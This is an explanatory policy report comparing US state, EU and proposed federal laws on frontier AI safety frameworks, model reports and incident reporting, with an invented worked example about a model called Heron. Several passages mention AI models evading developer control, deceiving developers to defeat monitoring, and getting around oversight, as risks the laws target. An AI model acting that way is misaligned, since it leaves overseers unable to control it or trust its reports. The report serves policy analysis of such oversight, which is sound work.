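# Minimum public safety reporting by AI developers and confidential disclosure to government

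## Safety reports on AI models and the laws that require them

In an AI safety report, a company that builds AI models describes the dangers it has looked for in a model, what it found and what it did about them. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, began publishing these reports voluntarily, and governments then started to require them. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025 and under California law since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Members of the US Congress have proposed national rules, and at least one proposal would override the state laws.

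AI developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer can test a model with its safeguards switched off, search the records of what the model did, and run it inside the company for months before anyone else sees it. Outsiders get the finished product and whatever the company chooses to tell them. California's legislature assessed voluntary reporting in the opening findings of its statute, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws. It credited the major developers with making publication an industry practice, but judged that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

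The US laws deal with one class of harm, called catastrophic risk. This is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring tools and bad medical advice fall outside the definition, however many people they hurt. The European list of risks overlaps with the American one and adds harmful manipulation.

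In the statutes, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computing power. A large frontier developer also meets a revenue or spending threshold and has more legal duties.

### Four documents and who reads them

A company's safety framework, which US laws call a frontier AI framework, is a standing document that states in advance which abilities would count as dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, notes that under California law a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. Regulators can use the framework to hold a company to its promises, researchers can compare those promises across companies, and investors can see which test results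 should delay a product.

A model report covers a single model and comes out when the model does. Companies usually title it a system card or model card; the statutory term is "transparency report". It has the widest readership, including banks deciding whether to build on the model and researchers choosing what to test next. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Britt, four US senators called these cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" and said that they help outside evaluators, governments and consumers make decisions. The comparison is a little generous, because nutrition labels use standard units, whereas under California's law each developer defines its own danger thresholds.

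Much of the content of a model report comes from an internal risk assessment, the developer's working analysis of what could go wrong. Some of these assessments cover models that no customer has used. Developers first use new models inside the company to write code and run experiments, and a model can do harm there too, for instance by getting around the controls on it. The public sees at most a summary of these assessments. In California, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets in writing. The official who reads that summary has to decide whether anything happening inside the company calls for questions now.

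The state laws also require a developer to file an incident report after a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury, or a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Emergency officials and police use these reports to respond. Legislators will mostly see a summary, which they can use to decide whether the law needs changing. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with the details anonymised and pooled, though it may also pass on individual reports.

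### Three channels

Developers publish some of these documents and disclose others confidentially to government. Competitors and people who want to misuse the model can read whatever is published, so the laws let developers remove some passages. Confidential disclosures go to a receiving body, the government office named in a law or agreement, which either may not publish the material or does not have to. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

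Disclosure to an outside assessor (a private auditor or testing group) can be more detailed than public reporting or confidential disclosure to government. The EU's Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply with the AI Act, calls for developers to use independent evaluators for most new frontier models. Kodama and Chen write that these evaluators should, where appropriate, get time with the model before release (the code recommends at least twenty business days), documentation, and versions of the model with few safeguards.

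The public, outside assessors and the state can learn different amounts about the same finding. Suppose a developer learns that a new model, with its safeguards off, can guide a novice through most of the work of growing a pathogen. The model report can state that the model crossed the company's danger threshold and describe the added safeguards in general terms. An outside assessor can repeat the test. But SB 53 does not require the developer to routinely send the details to the state. The law's confidential filings cover internal use and incidents. A developer that cuts a passage from a public report must describe and justify the cut as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

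### The laws and the pending bills

California's statute became law on 29 September 2025, and the other states have largely followed it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes, and the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, adopted California's thresholds and most of its definitions. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the main remaining differences are that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must pay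 a share of the new office's costs, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT. New York has already opened registration, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Illinois was the third state to adopt such a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the three states and groups their laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

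The EU's rules also cover smaller developers, because their computing threshold is ten times lower and they have no revenue test. A company can meet its duties by signing the Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have done. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies by other adequate means.

| Law or bill | Status, early December 2026 | Start | Who receives non-public reports | Coverage |
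|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Independent auditors, among others | Audit duty falls on large frontier developers |
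| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 | European AI Office | Models of 10^25 operations or more deployed in the EU, unless the office grants a waiver |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Key rules due within 180 days | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Models above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending |
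| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | In House committee | Rules due within a year of enactment, binding 90 days later | Federal Trade Commission | Any one of four tests: risky capability, users, downloads or computing |
| Coons-Britt-Schatz-Lankford bill | Announced in the Senate, September 2026 | None yet | Federal Trade Commission as enforcer | "Certain AI companies" |

None of the three federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

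The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three to the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Like the state laws, it calls for frameworks, model reports and incident reports, but it makes the Commerce Department the recipient. The biggest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, which is a federally licensed private assessor.

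With H.R. 8094, Representative Don Beyer instead seeks general information about how companies build and test their models: the sources and make-up of the training data, results on standard tests, the computing used, and how the model handles risky questions on subjects from weapons to home loans. Under the bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would write the detailed rules. It would also receive some information that companies need not make public, such as anything that would compromise a model's cybersecurity. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Beyer told reporters that he did not want companies "giving away their secret sauce" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*). The bill went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (U.S. House of Representatives,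 2026).

Much less is public about the Senate bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, named Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford as its sponsors on 24 September. The same four wrote the nutrition-label letter. The FTC would enforce the bill. It would require companies to disclose information about user data, safeguards and risks, according to Walter (2026), in *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*. User data is a consumer-protection subject, which suggests the bill is closer to Beyer's than to the FRONTIER Act.

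### Thresholds

The state laws whose thresholds are set out above all use the figure 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) for the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that the developer makes. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold, so the duties can begin well before the model is finished. DWT points out that companies that only use, host or build products on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

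Developers are also classified by size. In California and New York, a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the bill's leading Democratic cosponsor, puts the large tier at more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and the very large tier at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

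These tests classify companies differently. A well-funded start-up with $60 million in sales and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. An established firm with $700 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over the same three years would count as large under California's law but as an ordinary frontier developer under the federal bill. The federal test seems better suited to an industry in which companies spend billions before they sell much, because development spending is a better guide than sales to what a company may build next.

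### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the words and word fragments that it reads in training. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change, which is where the six comes from. (Some models use only part of themselves on any given token. For those, the parameters in use are the ones to count.)

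An invented model called Heron, for example, has 600 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens of text. The rule gives 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold. Its developer then trains Heron further with reinforcement learning, which uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and makes Heron a frontier model. The developer took in $300 million last year and $600 million over the last three years, during which it spent $2.5 billion on AI.

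Heron reached nine times the EU's threshold in its first stage of training, so the EU's rules apply if the company deploys it in Europe. In California the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic model report and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or submit quarterly summaries of internal use. If the company planned the reinforcement learning from the outset, it became a frontier developer on the first day of training. New York will treat it the same way from January, and Illinois, which has a closely related law, probably will too. Under the FRONTIER Act the company would be in the large tier and would need a framework and a yearly audit. H.R. 8094 would cover it based on computing alone, unless Heron were fully open source.

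If the developer's revenue reaches $550 million in 2027, it will be a large frontier developer in both California and New York from January 2028, even if the model has not changed. If another company legally obtains Heron's weights and uses 10^24 operations to adapt the model to laboratory chemistry, that company does not become a frontier developer under SB 53, because its own computing is below the threshold.

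### Why compute is an imperfect proxy

Legislators chose computing power because a developer can calculate it before training starts, which nobody can do for a model's danger. But the two are only loosely linked. Training methods improve, so the same 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year, and models below the threshold catch up with older models above it. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. These definitions don't count the computing done when a model is used, though a model that works on a problem for hours can do things that it cannot do in a minute. Conversely, a company that uses 10^26 operations to train a poor model must still file the full set of reports on it.

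California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Outsiders mostly cannot at present, because developers often do not disclose their parameter and token counts.

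One of the four tests in Beyer's bill tries to measure capability directly. It covers any model that performs well, or could with easy modification, at tasks that pose a significant risk to security, public health, consumer protection or civil rights, so it would include a small but dangerous model. However, a company might not know whether the law applies until it has finished testing, and might then dispute what "high levels of performance" means. Using compute as a first filter and capability as a second, as the four alternative tests in effect do, seems more sensible. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the summary, which mentions no power to lower them. If efficient small models do become the problem, covering them would take another act of Congress.

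### Federal preemption of the state laws

Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, and Congress has argued about preemption all year. In June Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the draft as covering topics from workforce training to international standards, with the provisions on frontier models mattering most to developers. The draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

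The FRONTIER Act developed from that draft's Commerce Department provisions after seven weeks of consultation, and its preemption clause is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which suggests that it would preempt existing statutes despite the word "new". States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, their protections for minors and their own purchasing standards. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and to enforce the federal duties.

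Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because it barred states from passing even light transparency rules, but endorsed the narrower July bill, according to a release on the site Capitol Releases. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties the preemption of state rules to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal reporting requirements, perhaps in a suit like those the trade association NetChoice has brought against internet laws, the ban on state rules would remain, and the country would have neither federal nor state requirements. The post proposes adding one sentence to fix this. The objection is strong because the sponsors could make that change without giving up anything they say they want.

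Senate negotiators have been working on a larger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days after that report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition letter asking Senate leaders instead for a strong federal minimum that states would be free to add to. A state could then require faster incident reports or wider coverage, and developers would follow whichever rule was stricter. Public Knowledge also signed the letter, so its support for the FRONTIER Act does not mean that it favors preemption in general.

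The bill's sponsors say that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state laws. The California and New York laws currently differ little. They share their thresholds and nearly all their definitions, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day one. The sponsors' argument is stronger when applied to the future, because New York's new office can add reporting duties by regulation and other states could pass their own laws. An executive order already directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT names the California and New York statutes as likely targets.

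Both of those statutes already include a milder way to avoid duplicate reporting. The state office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead if it declares that it intends to do so. New York would still require a copy of each report.

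## What a public report must contain at minimum

Less than three months before California enacted SB 53, Anthropic proposed a two-page version of a transparency law. Under the "Minimum Transparency Requirements" in Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a company would publish its safety framework on its website and publicly certify that it was complying with it. The company would also publish a system card whenever it released a new model or gave an existing one a substantial new capability. The card would summarise the tests, their results and the safeguards that the safety framework called for. The state laws that followed require the safety framework and the card but not the certification, and they make it illegal for a large developer to mislead people about its compliance.

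The proposal also sets minimum standards for the framework. The company would identify the models the framework covers and describe how it plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the standards, capability tests and safeguards it uses. It would explain how it can change the framework, name the corporate officer responsible for it, and describe how employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Before releasing a model, the company would separately confirm that it had put the framework into practice, and it would keep every version of the framework for at least five years. The proposal doesn't require a company to state a danger threshold, explain how it guards its model weights against theft, or mention models that it uses only internally, all of which the states later added.

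Anthropic kept the list short on purpose. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a post that accompanied the proposal, argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. Agreed standards might take years to develop, and legislators could require disclosure in the meantime. The leading developers already had frameworks, but they could withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful unless a law prevented it. The published documents would also help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. Anthropic wanted an explicit ban on lying about compliance so that an employee who exposed a lie would be reporting a breach of law, which existing whistleblower protections cover.

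### The safety framework

SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover ten subjects. Several concern the steps from testing a model to releasing it. The developer must describe how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results of those assessments. It must describe how it reviews the results and the safeguards when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside parties to assess the risk and check that the safeguards work. For biology, a developer might write that a model crosses the threshold when it helps novices do a laboratory task as well as trained students can, that it will release such a model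 only with a filter on biology questions, and that a named committee decides on the release.

The other subjects concern the organisation more than the model. The developer must describe its use of national, international and industry standards, how it secures unreleased weights against its own staff and outsiders, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and the internal governance that makes sure people follow the framework. It must also explain what prompts it to update the document and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. Finally, it must cover risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

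The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects as California's law but is stricter, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one rather than how it "approaches" it. This gives New York's attorney general a better argument against a framework that states only general intentions, though the act does not define how much detail is enough.

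Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's wording, but its framework duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Morrison Foerster advises developers to review the material they already have for California and New York. One carefully written document should work in all three states.

The federal list, in section 4(a) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has nine subjects and differs in a few places. It has no separate entry for applying safeguards. Two entries refer to "such mitigation" as though an earlier one had introduced it, so this looks like a drafting slip. The developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all, where California covers only extensive internal use. However, the federal list omits the management of internal-use risk, so the public would learn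 how a company decided to start using a model but not necessarily how it controls the model afterwards. (The developer would send summaries on that subject to the Under Secretary in confidence.)

The federal bill also defines catastrophic risk more broadly. It includes help with a cyber weapon, whereas the state definitions cover a cyberattack only when a model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A company that has a framework for California might have to add a chapter on skilled hackers who use its model as an assistant.

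All four texts require the developer to review its framework at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish its justification within 30 days.

### The model report

In California, every frontier developer's model report must give the developer's website address, a way for people to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output (text, images, sound), intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these seven items describes a test for danger. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't have to include anything else in the report, but the others do.

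A large frontier developer must add four summaries, covering its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model. It can put all of this in an ordinary system card. The New York and Illinois laws contain the same seven entries and four summaries. Throughout 2027, Illinois will require summaries of assessments under a framework that it does not yet require, but a large developer will already have a framework for California.

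A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. Deployment means giving a third party access for any purpose other than developing or evaluating the model. A model that stays inside the company does not need a public report, however capable it is. A substantial modification to a released model requires a new report. Under the state laws, the developer's own framework explains what counts as substantial. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set the criteria by regulation. The bill's examples are releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it, and adding a feature, if the change makes a new risk assessment necessary.

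The list in section 4(d) of the FRONTIER Act is close to California's, but it drops the website address and adds a description of any substantial modification. It also combines California's shorter and longer reports into one, so every frontier developer would have to include its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, but only for assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue". Only large developers need a framework, so a smaller developer without one could argue that it has no assessments to report. If the sponsors want risk results from every frontier developer, the bill needs to require them without tying them to the framework.

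Illinois and the federal bill both require a machine-readable format, which software can sort and compare without a person copying figures out of a PDF. The stated purpose in both is to make claims about models easier to verify. But a researcher could quickly collect every developer's biology scores only if the files had matching fields, and neither text names any. One company could supply a table of tests and scores, while another supplied a paragraph of prose in a file that a computer can open. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could fix this by prescribing a format.

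The federal bill also lets a developer delay the public report if a model is deployed under confidentiality obligations that apply for security reasons. This could happen when the developer gives a new model to a defence agency, or to a few companies that need to repair their software before attackers find the flaws. The developer may wait to publish until it first deploys the model without those obligations, but it must send the report to the Under Secretary no later than the day of the confidential deployment. The state transparency provisions have no such delay, so a developer subject to them would have to publish on time and rely on redactions. The federal approach seems better for a confidential release that lasts a few weeks, but the bill sets no time limit, so a model could remain in confidential use for years without a public report.

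### What H.R. 8094 adds

Representative Beyer's bill in the U.S. House, H.R. 8094, would require a broader consumer document. The bill's full title mentions information about "training data and algorithms", but its list of required contents has no entry for algorithms. A company would have to disclose the sources and make-up of its training data, how it collected the data, and whether it keeps what users type. It would also have to give the date when the model's knowledge ends, a history of edits, and its procedures for monitoring harmful incidents.

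The bill's use of standard tests would let readers compare two companies, which the state laws don't ensure. Such tests are less useful for the worst risks. Developers usually keep their weapons-related questions private because published tests can end up in training data and the questions themselves may reveal dangerous information. The bill also doesn't require a safety framework or danger thresholds, so readers would see a model's score without knowing what score would have led the company not to release it.

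In the table, "per model" marks a framework subject that H.R. 8094 would instead place in the information on each model.

| Item | Anthropic (2025) | California and New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: standards and best practices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Per model |
| Framework: danger thresholds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Framework: safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied | Per model |
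| Framework: review before release or internal use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Framework: outside assessment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Framework: how the developer updates it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Framework: security of model weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Framework: incident response | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Per model |
| Framework: internal governance | Named officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data governance only |
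| Framework: managing internal-use risk | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Report: release date, languages, intended uses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report: contact, output types, restrictions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report: risk assessments and results | Yes | Large developers | Large developers | Yes, if under a framework | Standard tests |
| Report: role of outside evaluators | No | Large developers | Large developers | Yes | No |
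| Report: training data and computing used | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Machine-readable format | No | No | Risk summaries | Yes | On the FTC's website |
| Public certificate of compliance | Yes | No | No | No | No |

### Describing, reporting and meeting a standard

A "yes" in the table can stand for very different burdens. Some duties require the developer to describe a practice, such as how it chooses thresholds or protects its weights. Others require it to report a result, such as the outcome of a risk assessment. A duty to meet a standard goes further, because the practice or result must be good enough by someone else's measure.

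The frameworks are almost entirely descriptive. California's entry on outside assessment, for example, requires a developer to describe how it approaches the use of third parties, and a company could arguably comply by writing "we do not currently use outside assessors, for the following reasons." That answer is a little harder to defend under New York's wording, "handles." It is harder still under the FRONTIER Act, which refers to how the developer "carries out" each practice, because a company cannot easily explain how it carries out something it does not do. Model reports must also state results, but none of the three state laws sets a score that a model must stay below or a level of protection that its safeguards must reach.

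These laws make a developer's framework a kind of standard by obliging the developer to comply with it. But the developer chooses the standard and can lower it by publishing a new version with a justification, which the laws do not require to be a good one. The laws also give lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, such as to "take test results into account", which are almost impossible to break, over specific ones, such as to delay any model that scores above 40% on a named test.

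State legislators considered stricter bills than the ones they passed. New York's original bill prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amended act has no equivalent standard. California's SB 53 followed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 also removed requirements to disclose testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that across the states the more demanding bills failed and the ones that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing.

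The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring developers to meet a standard. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering at least every subject in section 4(a). According to the bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, frameworks must conform to these minimums, but section 4(a) doesn't mention them. The sponsors should add a cross-reference so that developers can't exploit the gap.

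Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because they might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. That part of the bill penalizes misrepresentation and failures of process, such as refusing access or not responding to a report, but not a poor assessment in itself. Regulations could make corrective action mandatory, and the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a developer with inadequate safeguards might face no consequence beyond an unfavorable report.

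### Should the government set the standard?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) regards the lack of a standard as the central flaw in these laws. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That understates the FRONTIER Act, under which a verifier judges adequacy, though the bill does not directly punish a developer who fails. As evidence, ARI says that over two years each of the three leading companies walked back or worked around its safety commitments, with no outside standard to stop it. A disclosure law would have required those companies to publish and explain the changes, but would not have prevented them.

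ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that a federal regulator hold every framework to minimum standards in five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to define its thresholds by the model's behaviour or test results and say when it would notify federal authorities. The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed schedule, using companies' published research, independent work, and analysis from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. It could loosen technical requirements as safety methods improved, provided the level of protection did not fall.

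This partly answers Anthropic's point about obsolete tests, because Congress would not write the tests into a statute. But the regulator would still have to know what a good test looks like. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a different federal blueprint, argues that severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports depend on methods that do not yet exist and will take years to build. ARI's plan seems likely to face the same problem. A regulator with a statutory deadline and no settled science might copy the most common industry practice into a rule. ARI's ban on lowering protection would then preserve a weak minimum, though the regulator could raise it later.

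*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the Under Secretary's office will be unprepared and underpowered. If so, 180 days is not long for it to write minimum requirements for an entire industry. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers the bill's licensed verifiers because they can judge adequacy without detailed technical standards in the law. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the developer would still weigh the costs and benefits of a dangerous model and make the initial decision to release it.

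Anthropic, which made the best-known case for a transparency-only law, has since moved towards ARI's side of the argument. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company called for going "beyond transparency" to binding regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wanted qualified third parties to test models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency to have the power to block unsafe models. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic says it is more confident in some parts of the plan than in others and describes frontier AI evaluation as a young discipline.

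The 2025 argument is partly right, because tests do become outdated quickly. That is a good reason to keep particular tests and pass marks out of a statute, but it doesn't justify letting a developer omit which test it used and what the model scored. A law can require developers to report this information without prescribing tests or pass marks, but none of the US texts clearly requires it.

### One test, two reports

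The invented developer of Heron can show how much this matters. By 2028 it has passed $500 million in annual revenue, so it is a large frontier developer, and it is about to release a new model, Heron 2. Its framework requires a biological-risk test before release. The company runs the test and could publish either of two reports. The short one is:

> We assessed Heron 2 for catastrophic biological risk under our frontier AI framework and found the risk acceptable. No outside evaluator took part. We have applied the safeguards our framework requires.

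The longer report covers the same work:

> We gave Heron 2 a private test of 200 questions about why virology experiments fail. Our threshold is the average score of expert virologists, which was 41% for a group of thirty with internet access. With ordinary prompts, Heron 2 scored 29%. We then trained a copy to stop refusing, gave it search tools and spent two weeks improving the prompts, and the copy scored 38%. The margin of error is about 7 points, and the score was still rising when we stopped. We can't rule out that the model is above our threshold, so we are releasing it with the safeguards we use for models that are. The main safeguard, a filter, blocked 485 of 500 harmful requests in our trials. We tested only knowledge, so we do not know how much the model would help a novice in a real laboratory. No outside evaluator took part.

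Both reports arguably comply with SB 53. The short one mentions all four things the law requires a large developer to summarise: an assessment, a result, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps taken. The law does not define a summary. California's attorney general could argue that "acceptable" is a conclusion rather than a result, and the company could reply that the conclusion was the result of its assessment. New York's requirement for detail would not settle the dispute, because it applies to the framework, not the model report.

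An argument based on the ban on misleading statements is more promising, but it would still be difficult to win under either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The word "acceptable" doesn't show that the model may have been over the threshold. But SB 53 excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, and this company did apply its stronger safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer from knowingly giving a false impression on any required subject, with a similar exception for good faith.

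### What a useful minimum would name

The longer report allows a reader to check the company's reasoning, starting with the score. Taken alone, 38% sounds like a failing grade. The human baseline changes that, because experts with internet access managed only 41%. The margin of error then shows how little the three-point gap means. If the 200 questions are a fair sample of the many that the company could have asked, the usual 95% margin is:

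margin ≈ 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.067

The model's true score could plausibly be from 31% to 45%, and the threshold falls inside that range. The company would need about 1,000 questions to reduce the margin to three points. The virologists' average is uncertain too, since only thirty people took the test. An expert could work most of this out from the longer report and ask for a bigger test, but a reader of the short report would not know that the result was uncertain.

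The effort put into drawing out the model's ability, which specialists call elicitation, matters just as much. Heron 2 gained nine points from retraining, tools and better prompts. If the company had stopped at ordinary prompts, it could have reported 29% for the same model on the same questions and appeared to be twelve points below its threshold. A determined attacker would also put in the effort, especially after stealing the weights. A score is therefore close to meaningless without a description of elicitation, and a company with an incentive to find low scores can get them by putting little effort into elicitation.

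The safeguard figure also needs context. A filter that blocks 485 of 500 harmful requests lets 3% through. If each attempt were independent and the company never banned the user, someone who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.97^50). Real attempts are not independent and companies do ban people, so the true figure could be higher or lower. An outside researcher who has the block rate can at least ask how quickly the company notices repeated attempts.

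A minimum requirement for each catastrophic-risk test would then have the developer name:

1. The test, what it measures, the number of questions or trials, and which version of the model took it.
2. The threshold, and what the company does when a model crosses it.
3. The score, with its margin of error.
4. The human baseline, including who the people were and what tools they had.
5. The elicitation effort, including whether the safeguards were off and whether scores were still rising.
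6. The safeguards on the released model, and how well they performed in trials.
7. What the company still does not know, and why it decided to release the model anyway.

The minimum should also include ARI's requirement that a developer explain why its tests are sufficient. Heron's developer would then have to defend using a written test to measure a practical skill. Some tests would need different entries. For example, a trial of whether a model evades monitoring may have no sensible human baseline, in which case the developer should say so and explain what it compared the result with.

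A company could fill in all seven entries on this list for a weak test, with an easy threshold and poor questions. Scores would also remain hard to compare, because two companies that both report 38% may have used entirely different questions. But outsiders could see a test's weaknesses, and regulators writing standards later would have a record of which methods held up. The burden looks small, because a company that has run the test properly already has nearly all of this information. The longer Heron 2 report contains no question or laboratory procedure that would help an attacker.

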